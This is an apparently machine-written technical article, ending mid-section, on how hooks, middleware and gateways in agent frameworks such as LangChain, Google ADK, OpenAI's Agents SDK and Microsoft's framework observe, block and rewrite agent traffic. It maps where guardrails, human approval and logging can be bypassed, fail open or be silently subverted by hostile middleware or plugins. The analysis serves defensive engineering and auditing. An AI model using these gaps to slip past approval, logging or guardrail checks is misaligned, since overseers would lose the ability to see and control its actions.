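# Hooks, middleware and gateways in AI agent frameworks: points of oversight and points of attack

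## How an agent's messages pass through other software

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, outputs requests for actions such as reading a file or running a command, and continues from the results. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, prepares the model's input, carries out the actions and records the conversation. Many harnesses let developers attach their own code at fixed points in the loop, called hooks. Middleware is code that runs at these hooks and can read, stop or change what passes through. A gateway is a network service outside the harness that forwards requests between the agent and the company that runs the model. It can also read, stop or change what passes through it.

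Developers use hooks, middleware and gateways to log what agents do, stop dangerous actions and test models. These components also attract attackers, because anyone who takes over middleware or a gateway gains all the access its developer gave it.

### The agent loop

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a harness by its control over what the model sees, which tools it may call, how results come back, and when the run may stop. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and adds that the harness, not the model, determines what the agent can perceive.

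*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex adds to a user's request before sending it. When a user types one line, such as a request to add a diagram to a project's README file, Codex puts several items in front of it. One describes which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission. Others contain optional instructions from the developer's and the user's settings, and the current folder. Codex also attaches a list of tools with descriptions, which can include tools from outside services connected through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for that purpose. OpenAI's server then arranges all this into the final prompt and adds its own system message, so nobody on the user's side writes the exact text that the model reads.

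The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. In Bolin's example, the model calls the "shell" tool with a command that prints the README file. The model cannot run the command itself, so Codex runs it, appends the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. A single user request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

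Codex sends the whole conversation history with every request, so any software on the path handles all of it each time, including the output of earlier commands. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, so the harness itself rewrites what the model sees, even with no added middleware.

### Where code can intervene

Middleware can run inside the harness's process. LangChain's *Agent Middleware* (2025) introduced functions of this kind that run before and after each model call in LangChain, a framework for building agents. Such code handles messages as plain data, before the harness encrypts them for the network and after it decrypts the reply.

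A harness can instead start a separate program, or call a web address, and wait for an answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this at set events, including each tool call. According to Anthropic's hook reference, Claude Code passes the program a structured description of the event, and the program can inspect it, take some action and return a decision. The exchange gives the program only what the harness sends, but the program may have wide access to the machine by other means. Claude Code also lets plugins, which are installable packages of extra features, register functions that it calls in its own process.

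The gateway is the third place, and usually the only one on another machine. Anthropic describes it as a proxy that an organisation runs between Claude Code and a model provider. The reasons for having one are mostly administrative. Those Anthropic lists include keeping the provider's key off developers' machines, tracking usage, enforcing budgets and logging every model request for compliance. An administrator can also make the gateway compulsory, so that Claude Code will not start a session that connects anywhere else, including directly to Anthropic. All of its users' model traffic passes through the gateway, but the gateway receives no information about what a harness does with a tool call on the user's machine except the result that the harness reports in its next request.

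Someone who controls one point in a message's path can gain control of another. The Claude apps gateway, a self-hosted Anthropic product, can push settings to users' machines. Anthropic notes that these settings can include hooks that run shell commands. For that reason, Claude Code refuses at sign-in any such gateway whose name resolves to a public IP address.

Code at these points can observe, block or rewrite messages. The gateway in *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), which chooses a model for each request, can do all three. A proxy calls the routing software when the request's headers arrive, when its body arrives, and again for the headers and body of the response. Each time, the software can read the content, change it, or send back an immediate answer so that the request never reaches a model. Clients send ordinary requests "with no awareness of the routing layer".

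Observing, blocking and rewriting messages leave different traces. An observer can copy everything, including passwords, without changing the conversation. Blocking tends to leave a noticeable gap, such as an error message or an action that never happened, unless the component substitutes its own answer. A rewritten message is complete and well-formed, so the next piece of software processes it like any other. A logger only needs to observe messages, but if a developer attaches it at a hook that accepts altered messages, it can also rewrite them.

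### A worked example

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise minutes.txt, the 800-line record of a meeting. The application sends the request with two tools, one for reading files and one for deleting them. It also sends a seed, a number that makes the model's random choices easier to repeat.

A piece of middleware inside the harness adds a system message asking for plain language and removes the deletion tool because this employee has read-only access. The company's gateway then drops the seed, which the provider does not support, and changes the system message to a user message because the chosen model does not accept a system message at that position. The model replies with a tool call. The middleware fills in the file's full path and caps the read at 500 lines to save money, and the harness carries out the altered call.

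| Record | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| What the application sent | The request to summarise minutes.txt; a reading tool and a deletion tool; a seed |
| What the model received | The same request; a note in the user's role asking for plain language; the reading tool only; no seed |
| What the model returned | A call to the reading tool for the whole of minutes.txt |
| What the harness executed | A read of the first 500 lines of /work/docs/minutes.txt |

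Product documentation describes counterparts to most of these changes. LangChain's *Context engineering in agents* includes sample code that adds a user's preferred writing style to the messages, and code that hides all but the read-only tools from users with view-only rights. The documentation for Bifrost, a gateway product, lists parameters, including the seed, that Bifrost silently ignores in certain chat requests. LLM Gateway, another gateway product, re-sends a system message as a user message where the model requires it. This change may matter more than it seems to, because roles carry different weights. In OpenAI's interface, as Bolin describes it, system messages rank above user messages.

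The 500-line cap does the most harm here because the model can summarise only the lines it receives. The summary leaves out the last 300 lines, which may record the meeting's decisions. An investigator who looked only at the model's tool call would conclude that the agent had read the entire file. The employee may also see a slightly different summary from the one the model wrote, for example if it quotes the chair's telephone number and the gateway blanks it out.

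Saved conversations may not help to reconstruct this. In LangChain, persistent changes enter the agent's stored state, while transient ones alter the messages for a single model call "without changing what's saved in state". If the note about plain language was transient, a developer who later opens the stored conversation will not find it.

Researchers have given parts of this comparison names and definitions. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, separates the client-visible request, which the client actually sent, from the effective request, which the service executed after filling in defaults or rewriting the prompt. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, define a faithful relay. Let *b* be the body of the request that the client submits and *b′* the body that the provider receives. Let *r* be the provider's response and *r′* the response that the client accepts. A relay is faithful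 if

Pr[*b′* ≠ *b* or *r′* ≠ *r*] ≤ negl(*λ*)

for every strategy open to whoever operates the machine. The right-hand side stands for a quantity that becomes negligibly small as the security parameter *λ*, roughly the length of the cryptographic keys, grows.

This definition rules out rewriting but still lets the operator block a request by forcing it to fail. Xie and colleagues treat observing under a separate definition of confidentiality. The definition also applies only between client and provider. In the example, the gateway violates it by dropping the seed and turning the system message into a user message on the way out, and by blanking out the telephone number on the way back. The middleware never violates it, because the note was already part of *b* when the request left the machine, and the cap was applied after the client had accepted *r′*. The summary would therefore have lost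 its last 300 lines even if the gateway had changed nothing.

### Why nobody notices the difference

A model receives its input as a sequence of tokens, which are numbered fragments of text. Labels mark some stretches as instructions and others as the user's words, but these labels are part of the request, so anyone who can rewrite the request can also write the labels. The model has no second copy of the request to compare it with. In the example, the model receives 500 lines of minutes, and nothing in its context indicates that the file had 800 unless the tool's output mentions a cap.

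The user also has little means of detecting whether messages have been changed. If the user asked the model to repeat its instructions, the question and the reply would pass through the same middleware and gateway. According to Anthropic's compatibility guide for gateway operators, Claude Code treats the gateway as though it were Anthropic's own service and "can't tell which upstream you forward to". Xie and colleagues write that an agent can't distinguish the provider's exact response from a substitute.

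Even someone who obtained both copies would have to sort harmless differences from harmful ones. Claude Code puts a short block containing its version number and a fingerprint of the conversation at the start of its system prompt. Anthropic's server removes this block before the model reads the prompt, so the sent and received copies differ by design. The removal depends on the block's position. According to Anthropic, if a gateway puts its own text first, the block reaches the model. If a gateway merges the block with the text after it, the server discards the merged text too, up to and including the rest of the system prompt, so what looks like a formatting change could remove all of an agent's standing instructions.

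Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a partial exception on some Claude models. The service ties each block of the model's reasoning to the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message, and it can reject a later request that returns the reasoning with any of those altered. According to Anthropic's support page, coverage depends on the model and on whether the customer opened the account on or after 31 August 2026. The check can reveal that a conversation's history changed between two requests, but it has no access to what the user originally typed. A person also may not learn that a check failed. Claude Code, for example, responds by removing the earlier reasoning and trying again.

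### Why encrypting each connection does not help

Agents normally reach gateways and providers over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic. TLS keeps outsiders from reading or altering data between the two ends of a connection. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) points out that this guarantee covers only one connection at a time. A request sent through a gateway crosses at least two connections, so the gateway decrypts the request, holds it as readable text, and encrypts it again for the provider.

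A gateway can read and rewrite every message that passes through it, even when both connections are encrypted and every security check succeeds. The developer's machine verifies that it has reached the company's gateway. The gateway accepts the developer's credential, then presents the organisation's own credential to the provider, which accepts it. Encryption prevents eavesdroppers on either connection from reading the messages, but not the gateway, because both sides have authorised it to take part. Researchers have proposed signed responses and isolated hardware to limit how a gateway could abuse this access. Encrypting the connections also does not protect messages from middleware inside the harness, because that code runs before the first connection begins.

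### Authentication, integrity and auditing

Authentication establishes who is at the other end of a connection. In the gateway arrangement that Anthropic describes, each developer's credential identifies them to the gateway, and another credential, shared by all forwarded traffic, identifies the organisation to the provider. Even when both are valid, the provider cannot tell which words came from the developer and which came from the gateway.

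Integrity means that data did not change between two points, so anyone claiming it has to name the points and specify which changes count. Backman and colleagues note that the web's basic protocol allows intermediaries to transform messages and sometimes requires it, and that drawing a strict line between safe and unsafe changes is impractical. Their standard lets the signer choose which parts of a message a signature covers. The right choice depends on the user, since a researcher trying to repeat an experiment would miss the lost seed but an employee who wants a summary would not.

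Auditing means that someone can later check what happened against records. For the meeting minutes, the gateway's log would contain the seed if the gateway wrote it when the request arrived, but not if it wrote it when forwarding the request. Neither log would show the middleware applying the 500-line cap. To detect the cap, an auditor needs records from two different machines, showing the tool call as the model returned it and the command as the harness ran it. The auditor also needs some reason to believe that the components that made the changes did not also write the logs.

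## LangChain middleware and the guardrails built on it

LangChain has offered a ready-made agent loop since November 2022. As projects grew, many developers dropped it for their own code because it gave them too little control over the model's input. At first, LangChain responded by adding parameters to its agent. Separate parameters accepted functions to write the system prompt, rebuild the whole message list, choose the model, run a step before each model call, and run a step after it.

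The parameters often depended on one another, and developers found it hard to combine two versions of the same parameter, such as two different steps before the model call. LangChain also struggled to offer ready-made versions. LangChain 1.0, which entered alpha testing in September 2025, therefore introduced middleware. Each middleware packages its functions with any tools and stored data they need, and the developer gives the agent a list of middleware.

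Runkle (2026), who works on LangChain, argues in *How Middleware Lets You Customize Your Agent Harness* that some rules should be in code instead of in the model's instructions. "You can't prompt your way to HIPAA compliance," Runkle writes, referring to the American health privacy law. Policies such as removing personal data have to apply every time, and a model may not always follow its instructions.

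### The six hooks

The alpha version had three hooks. LangChain's *Custom middleware* now lists six.

| Hook | When it runs | What it may change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `before_agent` | Once, when the agent receives a request | The agent's stored state; it can end the run |
| `before_model` | Before each model call | The stored state, including messages; it can skip the call |
| `wrap_model_call` | Around each model call | The instructions, messages, tools and model for that call, the reply, and whether the call happens |
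| `after_model` | After each reply, before any tool runs | The stored state, including the reply and its tool calls |
| `wrap_tool_call` | Around each tool call | The call, its result, and whether the tool runs |
| `after_agent` | Once, when the agent finishes | The stored state, including the final answer |

The "before" and "after" hooks receive the agent's state, which holds the conversation and any extra fields the middleware defines. LangChain merges any updates they return into the state, so later steps use the changed version. The hooks can also make the agent jump to another point in the loop. In one of LangChain's samples, a `before_model` hook ends the run once the conversation reaches 50 messages.

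A wrap hook receives the request and a function, called the handler, that carries out the rest of the call. The hook can call the handler once, several times or not at all. A retry middleware calls it again after an error, and a cache can return a stored answer without calling it. The hook can also change the request before calling the handler. Another of LangChain's samples switches to a larger model when the conversation has more than ten messages.

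A hook can edit the conversation without returning any updates. LangChain's *Guardrails* includes a sample `after_agent` hook that uses a second model to check whether the agent's final answer is safe. If the second model outputs "UNSAFE", the hook overwrites the text of the answer in place and returns nothing. Someone reviewing a logging middleware would therefore have to read its code to tell whether it changes the conversation.

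### The order of execution

The first middleware in a developer's list is the first to handle a request and the last to handle a reply. With three middleware, the `before_model` hooks run in list order. The `wrap_model_call` hooks then nest, so the first calls the second, which calls the third, which calls the model. The reply returns through the third, the second and then the first. Finally, the `after_model` hooks run in reverse order, starting with the third.

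For example, a customer-service agent might have a logger, a redactor and a retry middleware, in that order. The logger and the redactor each use `before_model` and `after_model`, and the retry middleware uses `wrap_model_call`. The redactor replaces email addresses in messages to and from the model. A customer writes, "I'm ana@example.com. Who handles refunds?" The agent's instructions name ben@example.com as the person who handles them.

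1. The logger's `before_model` hook records the question with Ana's address in it.
2. The redactor's `before_model` hook replaces Ana's address with a placeholder.
3. The retry middleware sends the request to the model. The connection fails, so it tries again, and the model replies with Ben's address.
4. The redactor's `after_model` hook replaces Ben's address.
5. The logger's `after_model` hook records the reply with the placeholder.

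The log now contains Ana's address but not Ben's. If the developer swaps the logger and the redactor, the log contains Ben's address instead. To keep both addresses out, the developer has to split the redactor into one middleware for questions and one for replies, and put the logger between them.

| Order in the list | Question in the log | Reply in the log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logger, redactor | Ana's address | Placeholder |
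| Redactor, logger | Placeholder | Ben's address |
| Question redactor, logger, reply redactor | Placeholder | Placeholder |
| Reply redactor, logger, question redactor | Ana's address | Ben's address |

A logger at the top of the middleware list records the conversation roughly as the application and its user see it, and a logger at the bottom records roughly what the model receives and returns. A developer could compare the two logs to find most of what the middleware between them changed.

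Both loggers in this example would still miss some changes. All the `before_model` hooks finish before any `wrap_model_call` hook starts, so if a wrap hook adds text to the instructions, no `before_model` hook will log or check that text, whatever the order of the list. The failed first attempt is also missing from the log, because the retry happened entirely between the logger's two hooks. A `wrap_model_call` hook at the bottom of the list would give the closest record of what leaves the harness, but it would not include changes made by a gateway.

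The log can also vary within one run. A `before_model` hook changes the stored conversation, so if the agent calls a tool and then the model again, the logger records the history with Ana's address already replaced. If a middleware near the top of the list blocks a request by jumping to the end, the `before_model` hooks below it do not run, so a logger among them does not record the blocked request.

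LangChain advises developers to place critical middleware first. This works well for a check on who may use the agent, which can then stop a request before other code acts on it. It works less well for a redactor meant to keep personal data from the model's provider, because middleware later in the list can add text after the redactor has run.

### Removing personal data

LangChain's own redactor, PIIMiddleware (PII stands for personally identifiable information), recognises email addresses, payment card numbers, web addresses, and IP and MAC network addresses. It has no built-in detection for names, postal addresses or telephone numbers, but a developer can supply a pattern or function to find them. The redactor can replace each match with a label, hide all but the last few characters, raise an error, or substitute a hash, which is a code that is always the same for the same value. Hashing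 lets a developer follow one customer through the records without knowing who it is.

By default, LangChain's *PIIMiddleware* checks only the user's messages. The developer can turn on separate settings to check the model's replies and tool results. With the default settings, an agent that looks up a customer in a database would send the record to the model's provider with its email addresses intact, even if the middleware had removed the same address from the customer's question.

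When an application displays a reply as the model writes it, the user can see part of the text before the `after_model` hook receives the whole reply. Recent versions of the redactor therefore also filter the streamed text if the developer turns on checking for replies. They hold back the last 128 characters of each block until more text arrives, so they can find an address that arrives in two pieces. LangChain tells developers who write their own patterns to keep matches within that length.

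Redaction can stop an agent from doing its job. If the model receives a placeholder instead of Ana's address, it cannot pass the real address to a tool that looks up her orders. A JavaScript middleware that LangChain has since deprecated replaced each value with a unique marker and restored the original after the model replied. LangChain's *piiRedactionMiddleware* documentation warns that this method protects the data only from the model's provider. The data may remain in saved conversations, application logs, tool inputs and the final answer.

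Logs often have their own redaction settings, which can fail separately. OSV's *CVE-2026-41182* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes such a failure in LangSmith, LangChain's service for recording what agents do. Developers could set LangSmith's client software to hide a model's output. The software redacted the finished output, but when a model streamed its reply, the software also recorded each fragment as a separate event and did not redact those, so LangSmith still stored the full text. LangChain has fixed the flaw, which is listed as medium severity.

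### Asking a person first

The human-approval middleware pauses the agent before it runs any tool the developer has listed by name. Tools not on the list run without review. A person can approve each paused call, edit its inputs, reject it with an explanation, or answer in the tool's place. LangChain saves the agent's state during the pause so that the run can continue later.

If the reviewer edits a call, recent versions add a note to the tool's result telling the model that a person replaced the call, unless the developer turns this off.

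By default, the approval middleware collects all the calls from one model reply and pauses in its `after_model` hook. The reviewer approves each call as it stands then, but later hooks could still change it. These are the `after_model` hooks of any middleware higher in the list and any `wrap_tool_call` hooks. If a tool wrapper applied the 500-line cap from the meeting-minutes example, the reviewer would approve a read of the whole file, but the harness would read at most 500 lines. Putting the approval middleware at the top of the list makes its `after_model` hook run last, but tool wrappers could still change the call after approval.

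A newer mode pauses each call separately, inside the chain of tool wrappers. LangChain recommends it for new agents and advises listing the approval middleware before any middleware that retries failed calls or handles errors. Otherwise the reviewer gets the same question again at each retry, and the error handler may treat an invalid answer from the reviewer as a tool failure. The drawback of this order is that more code runs between the approval and the tool.

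Configuration mistakes can also make human review ineffective. A developer can set a condition for requiring approval, such as a large payment. LangChain evaluates the condition again when the agent resumes. If the result has changed to "no approval needed", the tool runs and LangChain ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. The condition therefore has to give the same result every time for the same call. LangChain also warns against refusing an action by answering in the tool's place, because the model will treat the reviewer's message as a successful result.

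Human approval also does not yet work with LangChain's persistent shell tool, which lets an agent run system commands. *Prebuilt middleware* lists this as a limitation that LangChain expects to remove. The same catalogue includes Auto mode, an experimental alternative to human review. Before each call to a listed tool, a second model estimates the probability that the call is risky or that the user did not authorise it, and the middleware blocks the call if the estimate is 0.5 or higher.

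### NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's toolkit for checking a language model's inputs and outputs. NVIDIA calls each check a rail. An input rail might use a model to check whether the user's message complies with a company policy written in plain English, and block the message if it doesn't. An output rail does the same for the reply to the user.

NVIDIA's earlier integration with LangChain wrapped one component of an application, so developers building agents had to set up the checks for each step by hand. The newer GuardrailsMiddleware uses LangChain's `before_model` and `after_model` hooks. According to NVIDIA, it runs input rails before every model call and output rails after every reply, including intermediate replies in which the model asks for a tool.

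If an input rail blocks a message, the middleware skips the model call and ends the run with a standard message. If an output rail blocks the model's reply, the middleware replaces it with a standard message that contains no tool calls, which ends the loop. A rail can also modify a message, for instance to remove personal data. The middleware then replaces the last user or model message with the new text.

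The rails run often but examine only the text content of a message. LangChain stores tool calls in a different field, so when a model asks to send an email, no rail examines the recipient or body. The message containing the tool call often has no text at all. Input rails also do not check what tools return, so a web page or file that an agent reads can influence the model unchecked.

NVIDIA recommends keeping output rails on so that they at least check the final answer before it reaches the user. This protects the user but does little about an email with confidential contents that a tool sent before the model wrote that answer. Some output rails also wrongly treat the empty text of a tool-calling reply as a violation and block the reply. NVIDIA suggests switching output rails off as a workaround, but notes that this removes the remaining safeguard for content from tools.

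Other middleware can fill part of the gap. Human approval covers the inputs of tools the developer lists, and LangChain's redactor can check tool results for personal data, though not for instructions planted by an attacker. LangChain suggests combining several guardrails, and its sample uses a keyword filter, redactors, human approval for sending email, and a model that checks the final answer. Such a combination protects tool calls and tool results only if its guardrails check the fields that carry them. A developer who adds NeMo Guardrails because it runs at every step could easily assume that it checks those fields.

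### No isolation between middleware

LangChain's *Overview* describes middleware as "not a separate runtime" when explaining how to place an agent inside a larger workflow, where the agent's hooks keep working. The hooks run inside the same program as the rest of the agent. For security, this means that a guardrail shares a process with any middleware it might need to guard against.

LangChain's guides describe no permissions for individual middleware. A developer cannot, for example, register a read-only logger. The guides present shared state as a convenient way for one middleware to pass data to another. When two wrap hooks write different values to the same ordinary field, LangChain keeps the value from the middleware higher in the list, so that middleware can overwrite a warning set by a guardrail further down.

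Two features in the JavaScript version of LangChain sound like security barriers but have other purposes. LangChain treats state fields whose names start with an underscore as private, which means it leaves them out of the result returned to the application. The JavaScript guide also describes a read-only context, where an application can put a user's identity or an API key, the secret that gives access to a paid service. Hooks cannot change the context, but they can read it, so hostile middleware could copy the key.

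LangChain's shell tool gives the agent's commands full access to the host by default, but the developer can run them in a container to isolate them from the rest of the machine. Even then, the middleware itself runs in the agent's process.

A hostile middleware could therefore read the whole conversation, alter tool calls after a guardrail had passed them, and register new tools. Because it runs as ordinary code in the agent's process, it would also have that process's access to files, networks and credentials. The order of the middleware list decides only when hooks run, so moving the hostile middleware down the list would not contain it. An investigator could not rely on logs written by other middleware in the same process either. When LangChain announced middleware, it said it would maintain a list of middleware contributed by the community. Anyone who installs community middleware trusts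 its authors, and anyone else who can publish an update to it, with the whole agent.

Faulty middleware is probably more common than hostile middleware, and LangChain's general advice may make some faults worse. Its good practices include "don't let middleware errors crash the agent". That is sensible for a logger, but a developer who applies it to a guardrail by catching and ignoring errors makes the guardrail fail open, meaning that the agent continues without the check. LangChain's *PII and secrets redaction* describes a gateway, which LangChain is testing privately, that instead blocks the request if its scanner is slow, unreachable or broken. Users then lose the service whenever the scanner is down, which may explain why a developer would prefer to fail open for anything less sensitive than personal data or passwords.

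## Hooks in the OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agent frameworks

The OpenAI Agents SDK (software development kit) mostly separates the code that checks messages from the code that changes them. In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) and the Microsoft Agent Framework, as in LangChain, one function can do both. The OpenAI, Google and Microsoft frameworks also differ in which steps of a run their checks cover and in what happens when a check breaks.

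### OpenAI Agents SDK

An application built with OpenAI's SDK can contain several agents. A triage agent might read a customer's question and pass the conversation to a billing agent, a step that OpenAI calls a handoff. Developers attach guardrails to individual agents or tools. An input or output guardrail is a function that examines a message and returns a result with a true-or-false field called the tripwire. If the field is true, the SDK raises an error that halts the run, and the application's code determines what the user sees.

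According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. If a triage agent hands a customer to a billing agent, the billing agent's input guardrails and the triage agent's output guardrails do not run. Developers can also set input and output guardrails in the configuration of a run, independently of any one agent's settings.

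A tool guardrail runs every time the model calls its tool. Before the tool runs, a guardrail can allow the call, skip it and send the model a message instead, or halt the agent's run. Afterward, a guardrail can allow the result, replace it with a rejection message, or halt the agent's run. A sample in OpenAI's *Guardrails* checks a tool's input for "sk-", the characters at the start of many API keys. If it finds them, the model receives a message to remove secrets before calling the tool, and can then try again.

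These guardrails cover only function tools, the ones that developers write themselves. They do not cover tools that OpenAI hosts or the SDK's built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and editing files, which include some of the most powerful tools an agent can have. OpenAI also notes that handoffs bypass tool guardrails, even though the SDK presents them to the model as tools, and that there is no direct setting yet for applying these guardrails to an agent that serves as another agent's tool.

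OpenAI recommends human approval for shell commands and file edits. When the model calls a tool that needs approval, the SDK pauses the run and gives the application a list of pending calls. The application approves or rejects each one and resumes the run. This also works for tools that belong to a nested agent. OpenAI's sample code prints "Approval required" and then immediately approves every pending call without asking anyone. The sample only demonstrates the mechanism, but if a developer copied it unchanged, those calls would run without human review.

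Developers use a separate function, the model input filter, to rewrite what the model receives, for example to shorten a long conversation or add a system prompt. OpenAI says the filter runs immediately before a model call, receives the instructions and the conversation, and returns the version to send. Input guardrails examine the input that the application gave the agent, so they do not check text that the filter adds later.

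Another filter edits what the next agent receives in a handoff. An experimental option, off by default, collapses the earlier conversation into a single message in the assistant's role. The billing agent would then receive the customer's words as part of an assistant message, which matters if the model gives different weight to different roles.

The SDK also records each run as a trace and by default sends it to OpenAI. Traces include sensitive data unless the developer turns this off. Grafana Labs' *Observing agentic AI workflows with Grafana Cloud* describes how a developer can add a second destination or replace the default so that OpenAI no longer receives the traces. Someone who gained control of this setting could copy an application's conversations, or stop traces from reaching the dashboard that the company's auditors use.

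### Google's Agent Development Kit

ADK's hooks are functions known as callbacks. Developers can attach them before and after an agent's work, a model call or a tool call. A callback's return value determines what ADK does next. If a "before" callback returns nothing, the step goes ahead. If it returns an object of the right type, ADK skips the step and uses that object as the result.

Suppose an agent has a tool that looks up exchange rates. If a callback that runs before the tool returns a dictionary containing a rate, ADK passes the dictionary to the model as though the tool had produced it. Google's *Callbacks* suggests using such callbacks to validate a tool's inputs, enforce policies, or supply stored or made-up results.

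The "after" callbacks for models and tools can replace the result. The callback that runs after an agent finishes can only add a message, because the agent may already have sent several. A developer who wants to censor an answer therefore has to use the callback that runs after the model call. In LangChain, by contrast, an `after_agent` hook can overwrite the final answer.

A callback can also edit a request in place and return nothing. Google's sample guardrail edits the request by adding a prefix to the agent's system instruction. It then searches the user's latest message for the word "BLOCK". If it finds the word, it returns a fixed reply and ADK does not call the model.

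In Python, developers can attach a list of callbacks to the same point. ADK runs them in order and stops at the first one that returns a result. The example in Google's *Types of Callbacks* puts a function named `check_policy` before one named `log_request`. If the policy check blocks a request, ADK skips the logger, so the log omits the blocked requests that a security team would want to examine. Putting `log_request` first would fix this.

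ADK does not count an empty dictionary as a result from a "before" or "after" callback. If a policy check returned one to block a tool, ADK would continue to the next callback. But if a tool fails and an error callback returns an empty dictionary, ADK suppresses the error and gives the model the empty dictionary as the tool's result.

Each of these callbacks belongs to a single agent. An ADK plugin is a module of callbacks that applies to every agent, model call and tool call in a run. Google recommends plugins for security policies. Plugins also have hooks that individual agents lack, including one that receives the user's message before any other processing and one that can change each message or tool result on its way to the user. In the Python version, a message changed by this second hook keeps its original identifier and timestamp, so these fields do not show that it was changed.

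According to Google's *Plugins*, a plugin's callbacks run before an agent's own, and if a plugin returns a value, ADK skips the agent's callback. This lets a company apply a policy that no single agent's callback can pre-empt, but it also lets an unrelated plugin bypass an agent's guardrail. Suppose one agent has a callback that blocks requests for medical advice, and the company installs a plugin that reuses stored answers. When the plugin has a stored answer, it returns it and the agent's guardrail does not run. This would be a problem if the answer came from an agent without that guardrail.

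Developers normally register plugins in the application's code. In Python, whoever starts ADK's web or API server can also load a plugin with the command-line option `--extra_plugins`, without changing the agent. Someone reviewing the agent's source code would not find that plugin. ADK places extra plugins after the application's own plugins, which can still block a request, but an extra plugin can alter a request after they have checked it.

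Google also supplies a plugin, Tool Call Integrity, that signs each tool call in the saved session with a secret key and runs the tool only if the signature is valid. It can therefore detect a call that someone without the key altered in storage. It does not check tools that run as steps, or nodes, in a workflow. OpenAI's approval system also leaves calls in storage when a review takes a long time, but its guide does not mention signing them.

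### Microsoft Agent Framework

Microsoft's *Agent Middleware* describes three types of middleware. Agent middleware surrounds an entire run, function middleware surrounds each tool call, and chat middleware surrounds each request to the model. Each receives the request and a function that carries out the next step, much like LangChain's wrap hooks. One sample replaces the agent's finished answer with the forecast "Perfect weather everywhere today!"

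Middleware can block a request by not calling the next step. It can also raise a special error, `MiddlewareTermination`, with or without a substitute answer, as Microsoft's *Termination & Guardrails* explains. Microsoft warns that stopping partway through a series of tool calls may leave a tool call with no result in the conversation, which can make the history unusable for later runs.

Developers can register middleware for every run of an agent, and the code that calls the agent can add more for a single run. According to Microsoft's *Agent vs Run Scope*, if an agent has agent-level middleware A1 and A2 and run-level middleware R1 and R2, a request passes through A1, A2, R1 and R2 before it reaches the agent, and the reply returns in reverse order. A security check in A1 therefore examines the request first and the reply last, but R1 can change the request after A1 has approved it.

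Microsoft's sample shows how this could mislead other code. An agent-level check blocks messages that contain words such as "password". If a message passes, the check sets a `security_validated` mark in data that all the middleware share, and a run-level middleware later reads it. The mark would remain even if another middleware changed the message after the check. As with LangChain's shared state, other middleware could also set the mark.

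A context provider is a component that supplies an agent with earlier messages, memories or documents. In the Python version, according to Microsoft's *Agent pipeline architecture*, context providers can also attach chat or function middleware to a run. A developer who installs one to give an agent memory may also be installing code that reads every request to the model, and this code would not appear in the agent's own list of middleware.

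Some agents in Microsoft's framework, such as the one for GitHub Copilot, send requests to another program or a remote service. Chat middleware does not work with these agents because they do not use the framework's own client for model calls. Agent middleware still works, so a developer can check the agent's inputs and outputs.

### When the check itself fails

A guardrail can stop working because its own model is unavailable, its settings contain a mistake, or its code crashes. It may then fail open, which lets the action proceed, or fail closed, which stops it.

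Google's documentation for its Agent Development Kit (ADK) is the clearest on what happens when a callback fails. In the Python version, an error in a plugin's callback reaches the application as a `RuntimeError`, so a broken check interrupts the run. The exceptions are the two callbacks that report a failed agent or a failed run, where ADK only logs errors.

Microsoft's guides do not specify what happens when a guardrail crashes. The next step runs only if the middleware calls it, so a crash before the call should stop that step. But other middleware can hide the crash. A sample in Microsoft's guide to exception handling catches every error in an agent run and returns a polite message that an error occurred. If a guardrail running inside this middleware crashed, the agent would not run, but the application would receive what looked like an ordinary answer, so the developer might not discover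 for some time that the guardrail was broken.

OpenAI's guides to the Agents SDK do not specify it either. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed if a review times out or is unavailable. But one of its sample output guardrails, which uses a second model to check for mathematics, treats a missing verdict as "no mathematics found" and lets the answer through.

OpenAI also publishes a separate library, Guardrails, that adds checks to its ordinary client software. By default, the library fails open, although OpenAI calls this "Fail-Safe Mode". If a check cannot run, for example because the developer gave an invalid model name, the library continues and reports that the tripwire did not trigger. A typo could therefore disable a guardrail, and the tripwire result would be the same whether the check had passed or never run.

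A check can also be wrong without producing an error. OpenAI's guide to guardrails contains a sample that should stop a customer-service agent from doing mathematics homework. Its condition is reversed, so the tripwire triggers when the second model classifies a message as *not* homework. The sample would block ordinary questions and allow the homework. OpenAI's other guide has the correct condition. A developer would find such a mistake by testing the guardrail with both messages it should block and messages it should allow.

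| | OpenAI Agents SDK | Google ADK | Microsoft Agent Framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What hooks can observe | The first input, the final output, function tools, model input, and traces of the run | The user's message, each agent, model and tool step, and messages to the user | Agent runs, tool calls and model requests, but not the model requests of some remote agents |
| How they block | A guardrail halts the run or rejects a tool call; a person can refuse approval | A callback returns a value, and ADK skips the step | Middleware does not call the next step, or raises a termination error |
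| What they can rewrite | Model input and handoffs; a rejection message can replace a tool result | Model requests and replies, tool inputs and results, and messages to the user | Messages, tool inputs and results, and the agent's answer |
| If the check itself fails | Not specified for the SDK; the separate Guardrails library fails open by default | In Python, a plugin's error interrupts the run | Not specified; a crash before the next step should stop that step |
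| Who can register them | The developer, for an agent, a tool or a run | The developer, for an agent or a whole run; in Python, also whoever starts the server | The developer, for an agent; the calling code, for one run; in Python, also context providers |

Companies can also distribute checks as packages. In an OpenAI tutorial, a private equity firm keeps its guardrail policy in one installable package. This helps the firm apply the same rules everywhere, but anyone who can publish a new version of the package can weaken the guardrails of every application that installs it. An attacker who can change the framework's own package does not need to register a hook.

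### Checks that run beside the model

By default, OpenAI's SDK runs an input guardrail in parallel with the agent. This saves time, but OpenAI warns that the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time the guardrail triggers.

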